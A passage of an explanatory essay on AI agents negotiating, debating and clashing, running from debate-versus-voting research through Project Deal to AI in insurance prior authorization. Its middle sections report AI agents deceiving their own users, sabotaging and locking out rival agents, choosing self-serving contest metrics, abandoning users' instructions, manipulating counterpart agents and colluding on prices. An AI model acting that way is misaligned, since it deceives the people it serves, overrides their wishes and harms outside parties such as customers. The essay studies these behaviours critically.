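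Newer models still have this problem, but better organisation can remove it. *Relic* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 of the tasks. A single agent succeeded on 26, an ordinary pair on 13, and a pair using Relic, a system that organises agents as equals without a leader, on 28. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a test in which agents plan physical tasks together, average success fell only from 48.8 per cent with two agents to 43.1 per cent with four, and the strongest models' success rates were fairly stable.

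When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, those running on the newer models Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because they avoided clashes by staying out of each other's files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still got their changes accepted.

Comparing a team of agents with a single agent is useful for a company that can choose between them. Two laboratories that won't show each other their data need separate agents, so it matters more to them whether the agents get a better answer by talking than by combining the answers each reached alone.

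### Debate or a vote?

Du and colleagues proposed multi-agent debate in 2023. In this method, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answer again, usually for a few rounds before a final vote. Early results looked good, but the models also get several attempts at the question, and those extra attempts, rather than the discussion, could explain the improvement.

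Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured the effects of voting and debate separately. They gave seven sets of questions to groups of five identical agents. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent scored 72.1 per cent on average, and five agents voting without discussion scored 76.9 per cent. When the agents debated and each saw all the others' answers, they scored 73.8 per cent after two rounds and 70.5 per cent after five. Llama 3.1 8B also did best with a simple vote, though debate helped it more than it helped Qwen.

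Their explanation treats an agent's belief as a set of weights. Suppose an agent has a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so it gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time. It then reads *n* answers, *c* of them correct, and adds each as one more unit of weight:

new belief in the right answer = (6 + *c*) / (10 + *n*)

If the agent reads five answers from agents like itself, it can expect three to be correct, which would leave its belief at 9/15, or 0.60. If only one is correct, its belief drops to 7/15, or 0.47, and if all five are, it rises to 11/15, or 0.73. Individual agents' beliefs rise and fall by luck, but on average the agents learn nothing. Mathematicians call this kind of process a martingale.

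The calculation assumes that a wrong answer is as persuasive as a right one. A correct proof should be more convincing than a faulty one, at least to an agent that can check the steps, and the average belief in the right answer would then rise. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts Choi and colleagues' result with a proof by Hu and colleagues that debate can beat voting under other conditions. Choi and colleagues also improved debate by giving correct answers more influence on later rounds.

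Discussion can also help when the agents differ. In Pappu and colleagues' mixed teams, discussion beat a plain vote on all five tests, including by 14 points on Humanity's Last Exam, where a vote lets several weak models outnumber a strong one.

When each agent holds part of the evidence, voting may be useless, as in the earlier example of the two coins. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) gives a practical version in which one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. Similarly, North and South each have a trial that the other hasn't seen, so their assistants have more to gain from talking than five copies of one model do.

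### When different models make the same mistake

A vote works best when the voters make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models from different companies make different mistakes. In one data set, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second data set, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

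Models from the same company or with the same underlying design had more errors in common. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Choosing the two best models may therefore give less variety than one would expect from two different companies.

A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64 per cent of questions and both are wrong on 4 per cent. A third of those wrong pairs match by chance, so about 2 per cent of the answers they agree on are wrong. Now suppose that the same questions tend to trip up both models, so that both are wrong on 12 per cent, and that they then match 60 per cent of the time. Both are right on 72 per cent of questions and agree on a wrong answer on 7.2 per cent. About 9 per cent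 of their agreed answers are now wrong, more than four times as many, although neither model has become less accurate. (The 12 per cent is an assumption, while the 60 per cent is Kim, Garg and colleagues' average.)

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even closer agreement. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but 15 attempts at a multiple-choice question will often include a lucky guess.

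When models agree on an answer that is marked wrong, the answer key is sometimes at fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had supposedly got wrong, and traced some of the models' near-unanimous agreement to faults in the test. So if models that share few design features all reject an accepted answer, someone should check whether it is correct.

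### One preprint, two reports

Agents can also share a mistake because they have read the same thing. Suppose that, before seeing either trial, both assistants read the same preprint, a paper that no journal has reviewed yet. Its results are four times as probable if the drug works as if it does nothing. Starting from even odds, each assistant reports a probability of 0.80. If an official at the health agency multiplies the odds as though the two reports were independent, the official counts the preprint twice, as would happen with shared patients, and gets 0.94 instead of 0.80. With a third assistant that had read it, the official would get 0.98. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect and cites several studies in which people made it.

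Double counting is harder to spot when the reports also contain new evidence. Suppose each assistant now adds its own laboratory's trial, with the likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/3 used earlier. North's odds become 4 × 4 = 16, and South's become 4 × 1/3 = 4/3. The reported probabilities, 0.94 and 0.57, no longer look like copies. Multiplying the two odds gives about 21 to 1, or a probability of 0.96. But this counts the preprint twice, so the official has to divide by 4 once, which leaves odds of 5.3 to 1, or 0.84. To make that correction, the official has to know that both assistants used the preprint and how much weight each gave it.

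Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, measured how quickly the error grows. A language model produced several reports on the same evidence, and Bara combined them as if they were independent. The estimated range contained the true value 94 per cent of the time with one report but only 26 per cent of the time with 32, because the range had narrowed around mistakes the reports shared.

Bara also proves that the reports alone aren't always enough to tell whether they share a source. The output of a program that grouped similar reports changed a lot with their presentation but hardly at all when the number of real sources changed fourfold. If two assistants described one preprint in different words, the program could easily count it as two sources.

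One remedy is to tell agents to count each source only once, but this can make them less accurate. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. They also told the models how strongly reports from the same source depended on each other, so the correct probability could be calculated exactly. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 more accurate when a source's three reports were copies, but less accurate when the reports had independent errors, because the model then ignored real evidence.

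Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly. When the reports were independent, this typically put their answers about 0.21 away from the right probability. Almost all of that error came from the instruction itself, so their answers without the instruction must have been close to perfect. Strong models can apparently do this arithmetic if someone tells them how the reports are related. North's assistant should therefore send South's assistant its probability, its sources and the weight it gave each source.

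### When to stop talking

Two assistants needn't debate a disagreement if repeated runs show that their answers may differ only by chance. If any answer would do, a rule can choose one. Otherwise, they can reasonably stop after a round in which neither adds a fact, a source or a calculation. Before stopping, each should list any evidence that only it holds and confirm that the other has used it, because groups in hidden-profile tasks often agree before they have shared and used such evidence.

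A disagreement that remains after the assistants share their evidence can be useful if it points to something a person could check. Suppose the assistants have pooled both trials and the preprint, and North's assistant reports a probability of 0.84. South's assistant accepts both trials but considers the preprint badly designed and gives it a likelihood ratio of 2. Its odds are therefore 4 × 1/3 × 2, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 0.73. The assistants now disagree only about the preprint's likelihood ratio, which a statistician can assess by reading the preprint. If they had compromised on 0.78, the statistician wouldn't know that the preprint was what needed checking.

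The assistants need to ask the statistician only if the answer could change the agency's recommendation. If the agency would recommend the drug at any probability above 0.70, both figures lead to the same recommendation, and the assistants can report both and stop. If it requires 0.80, the recommendation depends on the quality of the preprint, and the assistants should refer that question to their principals.

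## What happens when the people behind the agents want different things?

The North and South laboratories each want the joint statement to open with their own finding. A statistician can judge how good the preprint is, but not which finding should come first.

### Why evidence cannot settle a conflict of interest

In the used car example, the owner would accept no less than $12,000. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $14,000. Any price between these limits leaves both better off than no sale, but every extra dollar for the seller costs the buyer a dollar. Evidence can move the limits. If a mechanic finds a worn gearbox, the buyer may refuse to pay more than $13,000. But no price between the limits is the correct one, so an inspection can't settle which price they should agree on.

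Economic theory does pick out a price, but only by adding assumptions about fairness or patience. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites two classic solutions. In 1950, John Nash listed some properties that a reasonable settlement should have and proved that only one rule has them all. The rule chooses the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains. For the car, the product is

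(price − 12,000) × (14,000 − price)

This is largest at $13,000, where each side gains $1,000.

Ariel Rubinstein reached essentially the same solution in 1982 without assuming anything about fairness. In his model, two people take turns making offers, and each round of delay reduces what a deal is worth to them. If the seller makes the first offer, her share of the $2,000 is

(1 − b) / (1 − s × b)

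where s and b are the fractions of a deal's value that the seller and the buyer keep after waiting one round. If both are equally and extremely patient, her share is close to half, as in Nash's solution. If she keeps 90 per cent and the buyer keeps 80 per cent, she gets 71 per cent, which means a price of about $13,430. The buyer pays more for being in a hurry, whatever the condition of the car.

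Two sides with several things to settle can both do better by trading one for another than by splitting each one. Suppose North and South also have to decide whose press office will announce the statement. North values the first sentence at 7 points and the announcement at 3, while South values them at 3 and 7. If they toss a coin for each, each side can expect 5 points. If North takes the first sentence and South takes the announcement, each side gets 7.

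Agents often miss such trades even when they have the information to find them. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agents modelled the other side's preferences early and accurately, but didn't consistently ask for something they valued in return for a concession. Opening offers largely determined the final deals. Making agents spell out a trade before each offer didn't make the agreements more efficient.

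### Missed deals and bad deals

An agent can fail its principal by missing a deal that would help or by accepting one the principal would refuse. If the car's buyer could pay only $11,000, the agents should stop without a deal, so a high rate of agreement isn't always a good sign.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found that some buyer agents overspent and others kept bargaining for too long. They had nine models, all now old, bargain over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Each buyer had one of five budgets, the lowest of which was 20 per cent below the seller's cost. Buyers running on the small model Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in about 12 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent or less for the stronger models. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) recounts one example, in which a user wanted to spend $500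 on an iPhone listed at $1,000 and the agent bought it for $900. Other buyers kept asking for a discount after the seller had stated its minimum, until they reached the 30-round limit.

A larger budget also made the agents bargain less. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the highest budget than with the lowest, because agents tended to accept any price they could afford. Some told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price. A buyer therefore has a reason not to tell her own agent the most she could pay. But the agent needs some limit to decide which offers to refuse, so she might give it a lower one and have it ask before going higher.

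Newer and stronger models rarely accept deals that lose money. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts 9,840 times, and 98.9 per cent of the negotiations ended in agreement. The weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of cases, the middle group in 0.6 per cent and the strongest in none. However, *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports that agents running on a Claude Sonnet model tried to accept offers that would lose them money, even though they had access to their own costs or values. An ordinary program can prevent this by checking each price against the principal's limit before the agent may accept, but it can't determine whether a price within the limit is a good one.

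### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that traded real belongings for real people. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco for less than ten minutes each. It asked what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting anyone.

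Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one run was real, and the employees didn't know which until afterwards. In that run, which used only Opus, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then exchanged the goods, including a snowboard that went to someone who already owned an identical one.

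The mixed runs showed how much of an advantage the better model gave. The p-value in this table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model had no effect.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
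| Chance of selling an item (percentage points) | +6.6 | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The median item sold for $12, so a difference of two or three dollars is proportionally large. Some differences were much larger. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it.

The employees nevertheless rated the two models' deals as about equally fair. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, but the evidence for this is weak. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. That split would be unsurprising if nobody could tell the difference, but it is also about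 what we would expect if one user in five could tell that Opus had done better and the rest ranked the runs by chance.

Asking agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, and most of the difference disappeared once Anthropic accounted for that. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. The agents weren't ignoring their instructions, since one talked like a down-on-his-luck cowboy throughout, as its owner had asked.

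These results come from 69 volunteers at one company who traded cheap items with colleagues. All the agents ran on Claude, and Anthropic, which sells both Opus and Haiku, has an interest in showing that the better model is worth having. The runs that included Haiku were simulations, so nobody gained or lost anything from its deals. Opus agents may also have found better opportunities rather than bargained better, which would exaggerate the price effects. Still, the random assignment of models is a strength, and few other studies of negotiating agents have used goods that people actually owned.

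### When one side has the better agent

Zhu and colleagues found that using a weaker model hurt sellers more than buyers. They compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, with deals in which one side used a weaker model. Buyers using a weaker model paid up to about 2 per cent more, while sellers using one received 7 to 14 per cent less. They describe the sellers' loss as lost profit, but their figures compare prices. Since the sellers' costs stayed the same, their profits must have fallen by a larger percentage.

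If this pattern holds outside experiments, a small supplier with a cheap agent would lose a little on every contract with a large company that has a better one. The supplier might never find out, because it would not see the deals a better agent would have got.

But a more capable model doesn't always get the larger share. When Liang and Xu paired OpenAI models, replacing GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini as buyer lowered the buyer's share of the gains from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent, but capability didn't consistently predict shares between companies. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to the other companies' strongest models, while Google's kept 48 per cent as a seller and took 67 per cent as a buyer. When Qwen models negotiated with each other, the buyer got 70 per cent on average. A supplier choosing an agent should therefore test it as a seller,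 and again after each update.

Patience affected the split more than the choice of model did. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose by waiting, and these figures accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the split. That fits Rubinstein's theory and suggests that a principal could gain by telling an agent to act more patiently than the principal is. But the experiment gave the agents this information as fact, and in practice the other agent would have no reason to believe a stranger's claim to be patient.

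### Warm and ruthless negotiators

The largest study of agents negotiating with each other kept the model the same and varied the instructions. In February 2025, a team led by Michelle Vaccaro at MIT invited people from more than 40 countries to write instructions for an agent. The agents then negotiated over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analyses more than 180,000 of these negotiations.

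Agents with warm, friendly instructions did better on all the main measures, including how often they reached a deal. Dominant agents claimed more in the deals they reached, but an agent can gain more per deal and still earn less overall. For example, an agent that gains $600 in half its negotiations earns an average of $300, while one that gains $450 in 80 per cent of them earns $360. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", which was told that only winning mattered. Other agents routinely walked away from it. "Therapist 2.0", which was told to build rapport and then get as much value as possible, reached deals and did well in them.

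These are correlations, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other ways. AI agents, rather than people who would have to live with the deal, rated how satisfied each counterpart felt. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are too poor for it to leave.

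One of the agents that claimed the most value relied on messages that tricked opposing agents into revealing their private limits. Its counterparts rated it among the worst in the competition, but a principal who never expects to meet the other side again may not care. The trick uses an opposing agent's readiness to follow instructions against that agent's own principal, much as a helpful tone gave away the car seller's minimum.

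Instructions mattered much more here than in Project Deal, but the two studies tested different things. Project Deal only compared people who had asked for aggressive bargaining with people who hadn't, in a friendly market, while the MIT competitors spent time refining whole strategies. The overall winner had its agent analyse its goals, the other side's likely priorities and its own walk-away point before making an offer. Neither study varied both the model and the quality of the instructions, so we can't tell from them which matters more.

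A principal can also stay involved after giving instructions. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared negotiations in which one agent could consult its user with negotiations in which neither could. Another AI model played the user. Across 11,200 runs, the side with a user earned 13.7 per cent more on average, and a conversation before the negotiation produced about half of that gain. A user who said little more than "I'll leave it to you" gained nothing.

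However, agents with a user were about twice as likely to mislead or improperly pressure the other side, for instance by inventing rival buyers. In 14.3 per cent of games, they also misled or pressured their own user, for instance by misreporting an offer or inventing a deadline. Pan and colleagues found no link between this behaviour and better payouts, so users couldn't have detected it from their payouts.

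### Three agents and one program

In a sale, each agent knows that the other side wants something different. In Anthropic's conflicting-goals experiment, published in August 2026, no agent knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one Python program, each in a different programming language, but the program could end up in only one of those languages. Anthropic ran 120 groups for each model it tested and watched each group for four hours.

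All the models quickly took the others' changes for deliberate obstruction. They shut one another out of the shared computer, stopped one another's work and disguised their own. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds:

- force, where one agent locked the others out
- withdrawal, where all but one gave up
- truce, where all three agreed on how to end the conflict
- no settlement

Ninety-eight per cent of the runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the successful runs, the agents realised that they had conflicting instructions, apologised in writing, removed their hostile code and asked for a human to step in.

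The 98 per cent figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs, Mythos 5 initially locked the other agents out and later reversed this. Anthropic notes that the most capable models could act forcefully sooner, and that being good at a task doesn't make a model good at getting along with others.

The set-up made sabotage unusually easy, because the agents shared a computer and had enough control over it to remove one another. North's and South's assistants can only send each other messages. But agents working for different people do share files in some projects, as Alice's and Bob's did, and a person who found a colleague undoing her work would probably ask why before fighting back.

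### A contest on one side's terms

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents ended the conflict by agreeing to compare how well the program performed in each language and let the winner keep it. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, had chosen this measure with that advantage in mind. In its private reasoning, it called the idea "self-serving but genuinely principled" and noted that Rust would probably win. It also warned itself not to be seen as "metric shopping", or picking a measure for the result it gives. Rust won, and the agents working in Go and TypeScript gave up the program, abandoning their users' instructions.

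The contest replaced a conflict of interest with the factual question of which version runs faster. Any of the agents could check the answer, just as any agent on EinsteinArena can run the verifier. But EinsteinArena's agents choose to work on a problem whose measure is already fixed, while here the choice of measure decided the winner. If the agents had compared how many of a company's programmers could maintain each version, TypeScript might have won.

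The agents that lost did nothing wrong by honoring the result, since nobody would agree to a contest if losers always dropped out. But they should have checked with their users before accepting a contest that could leave those users with nothing they had asked for. The users might have had reasons for their requests that the agents didn't know, such as a team that can't read Rust. Anthropic counts such a contest as a truce, so a high rate of truces doesn't mean that most users got an acceptable result.

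The three agents could each have named one measure before any of them knew the results, then scored the program on all three measures. Drawing lots would have been fairer than using a measure picked by one side, though it might have produced a worse program. Asking the users would have been better than either, since their wishes may have been compatible. A user who asked for Rust because the program was slow might have been happy with any fast version.

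The same problem could arise between the laboratories. North's assistant might propose that the statement open with whichever trial found the larger effect. That rule favors North, whose trial found an effect of 15 percentage points to South's two, even though it sounds neutral and South's assistant could confirm from the published counts which effect was larger. South's assistant should ask which other rules would be just as reasonable, and whether North would have proposed this one if the figures had been reversed.

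### Agreement at other people's expense

All the conflicts described so far hurt one of the principals when they go badly. Agents can also reach an agreement that suits every principal but harms people who have no agent in the exchange.

Anthropic placed three to eight seller agents in a pricing game. Each agent bought the same product at a wholesale price of 10 and had instructions to maximise its own profit. In this kind of game, named after the economist Joseph Bertrand, customers buy from the cheapest seller. If four sellers charge 14 and share 100 customers equally, each makes a profit of 100. A seller that cuts its price to 13.99 gets all 100 customers and makes 399. The others then have to undercut it, and this continues until the price is barely above 10. If the four agree to stay at 14, their customers pay 400 more in total than they would at the wholesale price.

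When the agents had a private channel, they began to coordinate in the first round, when one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Companies that did this would break competition law in many countries. The agents weren't told to make an agreement, but making one was a good way to follow their instructions.

Taking away the private channel didn't stop the agents. They could still see one another's prices on a public board, and they matched those prices to the penny. Matching alone doesn't prove coordination, because competition would also push all the sellers to the same price. But competition would keep that price close to 10. Anthropic describes what the agents did as collusion.

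The agents' similarity may have helped them coordinate. Anthropic found in the same research that copies of one model tend to make the same choices, so each seller could expect the others to respond to a price as it would. Sellers using models from different companies might find it harder to coordinate. Similarity can also hurt the agents. In a repeated game where cooperation earned them more, they all betrayed one another at the same time and all earned less.

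The health agency and the patients are also outside the conversation between North's and South's assistants. Suppose South's assistant accepts the sentence "the drug reduces relapse" in return for the right to announce the statement. North gets its finding and South gets the publicity, so both laboratories have a reason to approve the text. But the pooled trials support the sentence no better than before. The assistants should instead use the evidence to decide what the statement claims, and bargain only over matters such as who announces it.

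## What happens in medicine, insurance and law when each side uses its own AI?

North and South can separate what their statement claims from what each laboratory wants, but American hospitals and insurers find this harder. Insurers require prior authorization for many treatments, which means the doctor must ask the insurer first and show that the patient needs the treatment. Whether the patient meets the insurer's criteria is often a factual question, but the hospital earns money if the answer is yes and the insurer saves money if it is no.

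Health care providers and insurers both now use AI. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 37 per cent of large insurers used it for prior authorization. But the two sides' tools rarely communicate directly. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop of senior people from hospitals, insurers and technology firms, says that only 40 per cent of prior authorization transactions are automated. Most of the rest go by telephone or fax. Even an automated transaction may be just an electronic form, so people or ordinary software often carry the text from one side's AI to the other's.

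### From request to appeal

ENTtoday's *The Battle of the Bots Comes to Prior Authorization* (2026) describes the case of an eight-year-old with recurring ear infections. A specialist, Dr. Troublefield, judged that the child needed ear tubes and surgery to remove the adenoids. The insurer denied the request, even though the child's records documented the infections well. If both sides used AI, a request like this would go through four steps.

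First, the hospital's tool takes the diagnosis and past treatments from the child's record, fills in the insurer's form and drafts a letter explaining why the child needs surgery. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) scored such letters from three models. All three models' letters were almost perfect on clinical accuracy and on listing earlier treatments, but the administrative parts were weak. The letters differed most in how well they anticipated an insurer's reasons for refusing. Those reasons are hard to learn because insurers' rules vary. PHTI counts more than 5,000 procedure codes that need prior authorization from at least one of four large insurers, and only 3 per cent of them need it from all four.

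Hospital staff can check the letter before sending it. However, Mello and colleagues found that some staff who prepare these requests at Stanford's hospitals understand very little about how generative AI works, so they may not know which mistakes to look for.

Next, the insurer's tool compares the request with its policy. It approves straightforward requests and sends the others to a clinician. UnitedHealth, Cigna and Aetna all say AI doesn't deny care. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter, who works for a company that handles billing for hospitals, agrees that this is technically true but points out that the software selects which requests a clinician might deny. She adds that insurers often keep their tools' criteria secret, so a hospital can't tell which extra details would get a request approved.

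In the third step, the clinician reads the file, perhaps with an AI-written summary, and denies the request. The hospital may not know whether the insurer used AI, because fewer than a quarter of insurers tell hospitals and doctors when they do, according to Mello and colleagues.

Finally, the hospital's tool drafts an appeal that answers the reasons for the denial. Patients can also use AI to appeal. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Texas refused several requests for a liver transplant for Amy Smith, a teacher from Kentucky with bile duct cancer. She won approval with help from Claimable, a company that uses AI to write appeals, and received her new liver in May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026). We can't tell from one case whether the AI made the difference. If an insurer rejects an appeal, patients with private insurance can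 ask for an external review by an independent organisation, an option North and South don't have.

### How many denials are wrong?

Insurers initially deny about one request in ten, according to PHTI. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public health insurance for older Americans, patients and doctors appeal 12 per cent of denials and win 82 per cent of those appeals. According to newer figures in the Los Angeles Times, patients of five large insurers won about half of their appeals in 2025, and nine out of ten in some plans.

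A high success rate on appeal doesn't mean that most denials are wrong, because people presumably appeal their strongest cases and may win by adding a document that the first request lacked. Out of 100 Medicare Advantage denials, patients and doctors appeal 12 and win about ten. *Follow the Cuts in American Healthcare From 2001 to 2026* reports that federal auditors examined a random sample of such denials from one week in 2019 and found that 13 per cent of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. By the auditors' count, then, most of the denials followed the rules, and auditors can often work out a right answer from the rules and the file. The patients whose denials broke the rules were not necessarily the ones who appealed.

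These figures also make the effect of AI harder to measure. If AI makes appeals easier to file, hospitals will probably appeal weaker cases and win a smaller share of them, even if insurers decide exactly as before. Researchers could learn more by repeating the auditors' check on random denials from before and after an insurer adopted its AI tools.

### Do the two sides' tools cancel out?

PHTI estimates that each round of a prior authorization request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the hospital or doctor $20 to $30. If AI halved the cost of a round but doubled the number of rounds, nobody would save money and the patient would wait longer. Several people at PHTI's workshop had seen "bot wars", in which automated replies multiplied the messages about a single request. PHTI has so far found no evidence that AI has lowered the average cost of a claim once the price of the AI is included.

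Cheaper appeals give hospitals a reason to send more of them. *Variation in medical claim denials* cites a study of refused bills in which appealing cost about half the revenue at stake. At that price, a hospital that cares only about money should appeal when it has a better than even chance of winning. If AI cut the cost to 5 per cent of the revenue, a chance of just over one in 20 would be enough. A co-founder of the start-up Penguin Ai told Healthcare Brew (2025) that some hospitals and doctors have bought agents that keep "appealing everything". His company sells AI to both sides, so he has an interest in saying so, but the effect of lower costs makes his claim plausible.

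AI tools that record doctors' visits capture more details, which lets hospitals bill for more complex care. PHTI reports that some insurers have responded with across-the-board payment cuts. Such cuts would also affect hospitals that don't use these tools, giving them a reason to buy them. In CNA's *US insurers and hospitals turn to new AI for age-old battle*, Christina Silcox, a health-policy researcher at Duke University, says "no one's going to win" when bots face bots.

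Mello and colleagues are more hopeful about some uses. Insurers approve most requests, so software could approve the clear ones immediately and leave clinicians more time for the rest. It could also find missing documents before the hospital submits a request. Optum Rx, which manages drug benefits for insurers, reported that a pilot at the Cleveland Clinic had 88 per cent fewer appeals and 68 per cent fewer denials for missing information. These are the company's own figures from a narrow use, and nobody has shown that they would hold elsewhere.

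In PHTI's example of how such a check could work during a patient's visit, a doctor requests 18 sessions of physical therapy, but the guideline supports 12. The system offers to approve 12 immediately and lists what the doctor would need to submit to justify the other six. The doctor learns the insurer's rule before either side sends a letter.

This helps most when the two sides disagree because they have different information, and less when clinicians disagree about what a patient needs. Insurers also define "medical necessity" differently, so a hospital and an insurer can describe a patient's condition in the same way and disagree only about what the term means. From January 2027, a federal rule will require many public and marketplace plans to let doctors' software retrieve requirements and receive decisions electronically. The rule will standardise how this information is exchanged, but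 not what counts as necessary.

The tools could also make hospitals give up too easily. Some learn from an insurer's past decisions to predict which appeals will succeed. If the insurer has always refused a certain treatment, the hospital's tool will advise against appealing, however good the patient's case is. Mello and colleagues warn that this rewards an insurer for continuing to refuse.

### Two agents and one request

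*CHI-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the agents exchange messages directly. It simulated the software that hospitals and insurers use, with a handbook of 1,290 documents on medical and insurance rules. One agent prepared requests for the hospital and the other reviewed them for the insurer. Both ran on GPT-5.5.

Working alone, the hospital's agent handled 30.4 per cent of 23 requests correctly. With the insurer's agent involved, the pair completed none, which is not far below the two or so one would expect even if talking caused no extra trouble. The pair had to pass every check on both sides, and GPT-5.5 had passed 32 per cent of a separate set of insurer reviews, so the expected success rate was about 10 per cent (0.304 × 0.32).

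In 18 of the requests, the two agents never completed the decision by the insurer's medical director. Five requests called for a peer-to-peer review, in which the hospital's doctor talks to the insurer's doctor. This is the usual way to escalate a disputed request. The agents didn't ask for a review in any of the five, although they held two that the tasks didn't call for. A hospital that automates its requests should therefore use a fixed rule to trigger the review, for example after a second denial on clinical grounds, rather than rely on the agent to ask for it.

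One company could eventually supply both agents. Healthcare Uncovered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*, from critics of the industry, describes patent filings by subsidiaries of UnitedHealth Group for software that writes requests, denies them, appeals the denials and reviews the appeals. The filings don't show that anyone uses the software. If a hospital did, its appeal would depend on a tool from the group of companies that had refused to pay.

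### Medicare's experiment

Traditional Medicare, which the US government runs itself, rarely required prior authorization until January 2026, when a pilot called WISeR began requiring it for selected procedures in six states. Six private contractors review the requests with the help of AI. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett that compared these states with the rest of the country. Over the first six months, steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0 per cent and the other targeted procedures by 19.5 per cent, relative to the other states.

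Neprash said they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Their comparison also can't show what AI contributed, because patients in the other states didn't need this approval at all. To isolate AI's effect, Medicare could randomly assign some requests to reviewers who don't use AI.

The contractors earn a share of the savings when a request doesn't lead to a payment (Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). A clinician must review every denial, and the contractor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal. That penalty may be too weak, because a contractor would keep its payment for about 90 per cent of its denials if patients appealed and won at the same rates as in Medicare Advantage. Contractors would have less reason to deny valid requests if an independent reviewer checked a random sample of their decisions and their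 pay depended on how many were upheld.

The evidence of delay is better. Between January and March, Medicare's administrators wrote to four of the six contractors about problems including backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained the letters by suing the government. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026), the group's account of an earlier batch of records, also describes reports of harm to patients. According to Healthcare Uncovered, one contractor in Washington State had approved only 47 per cent of the requests it had decided by 30 March. The low approval rate may be partly intentional, since Medicare chose these procedures because it suspected that doctors overused them.

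### Leaving the denial to a clinician

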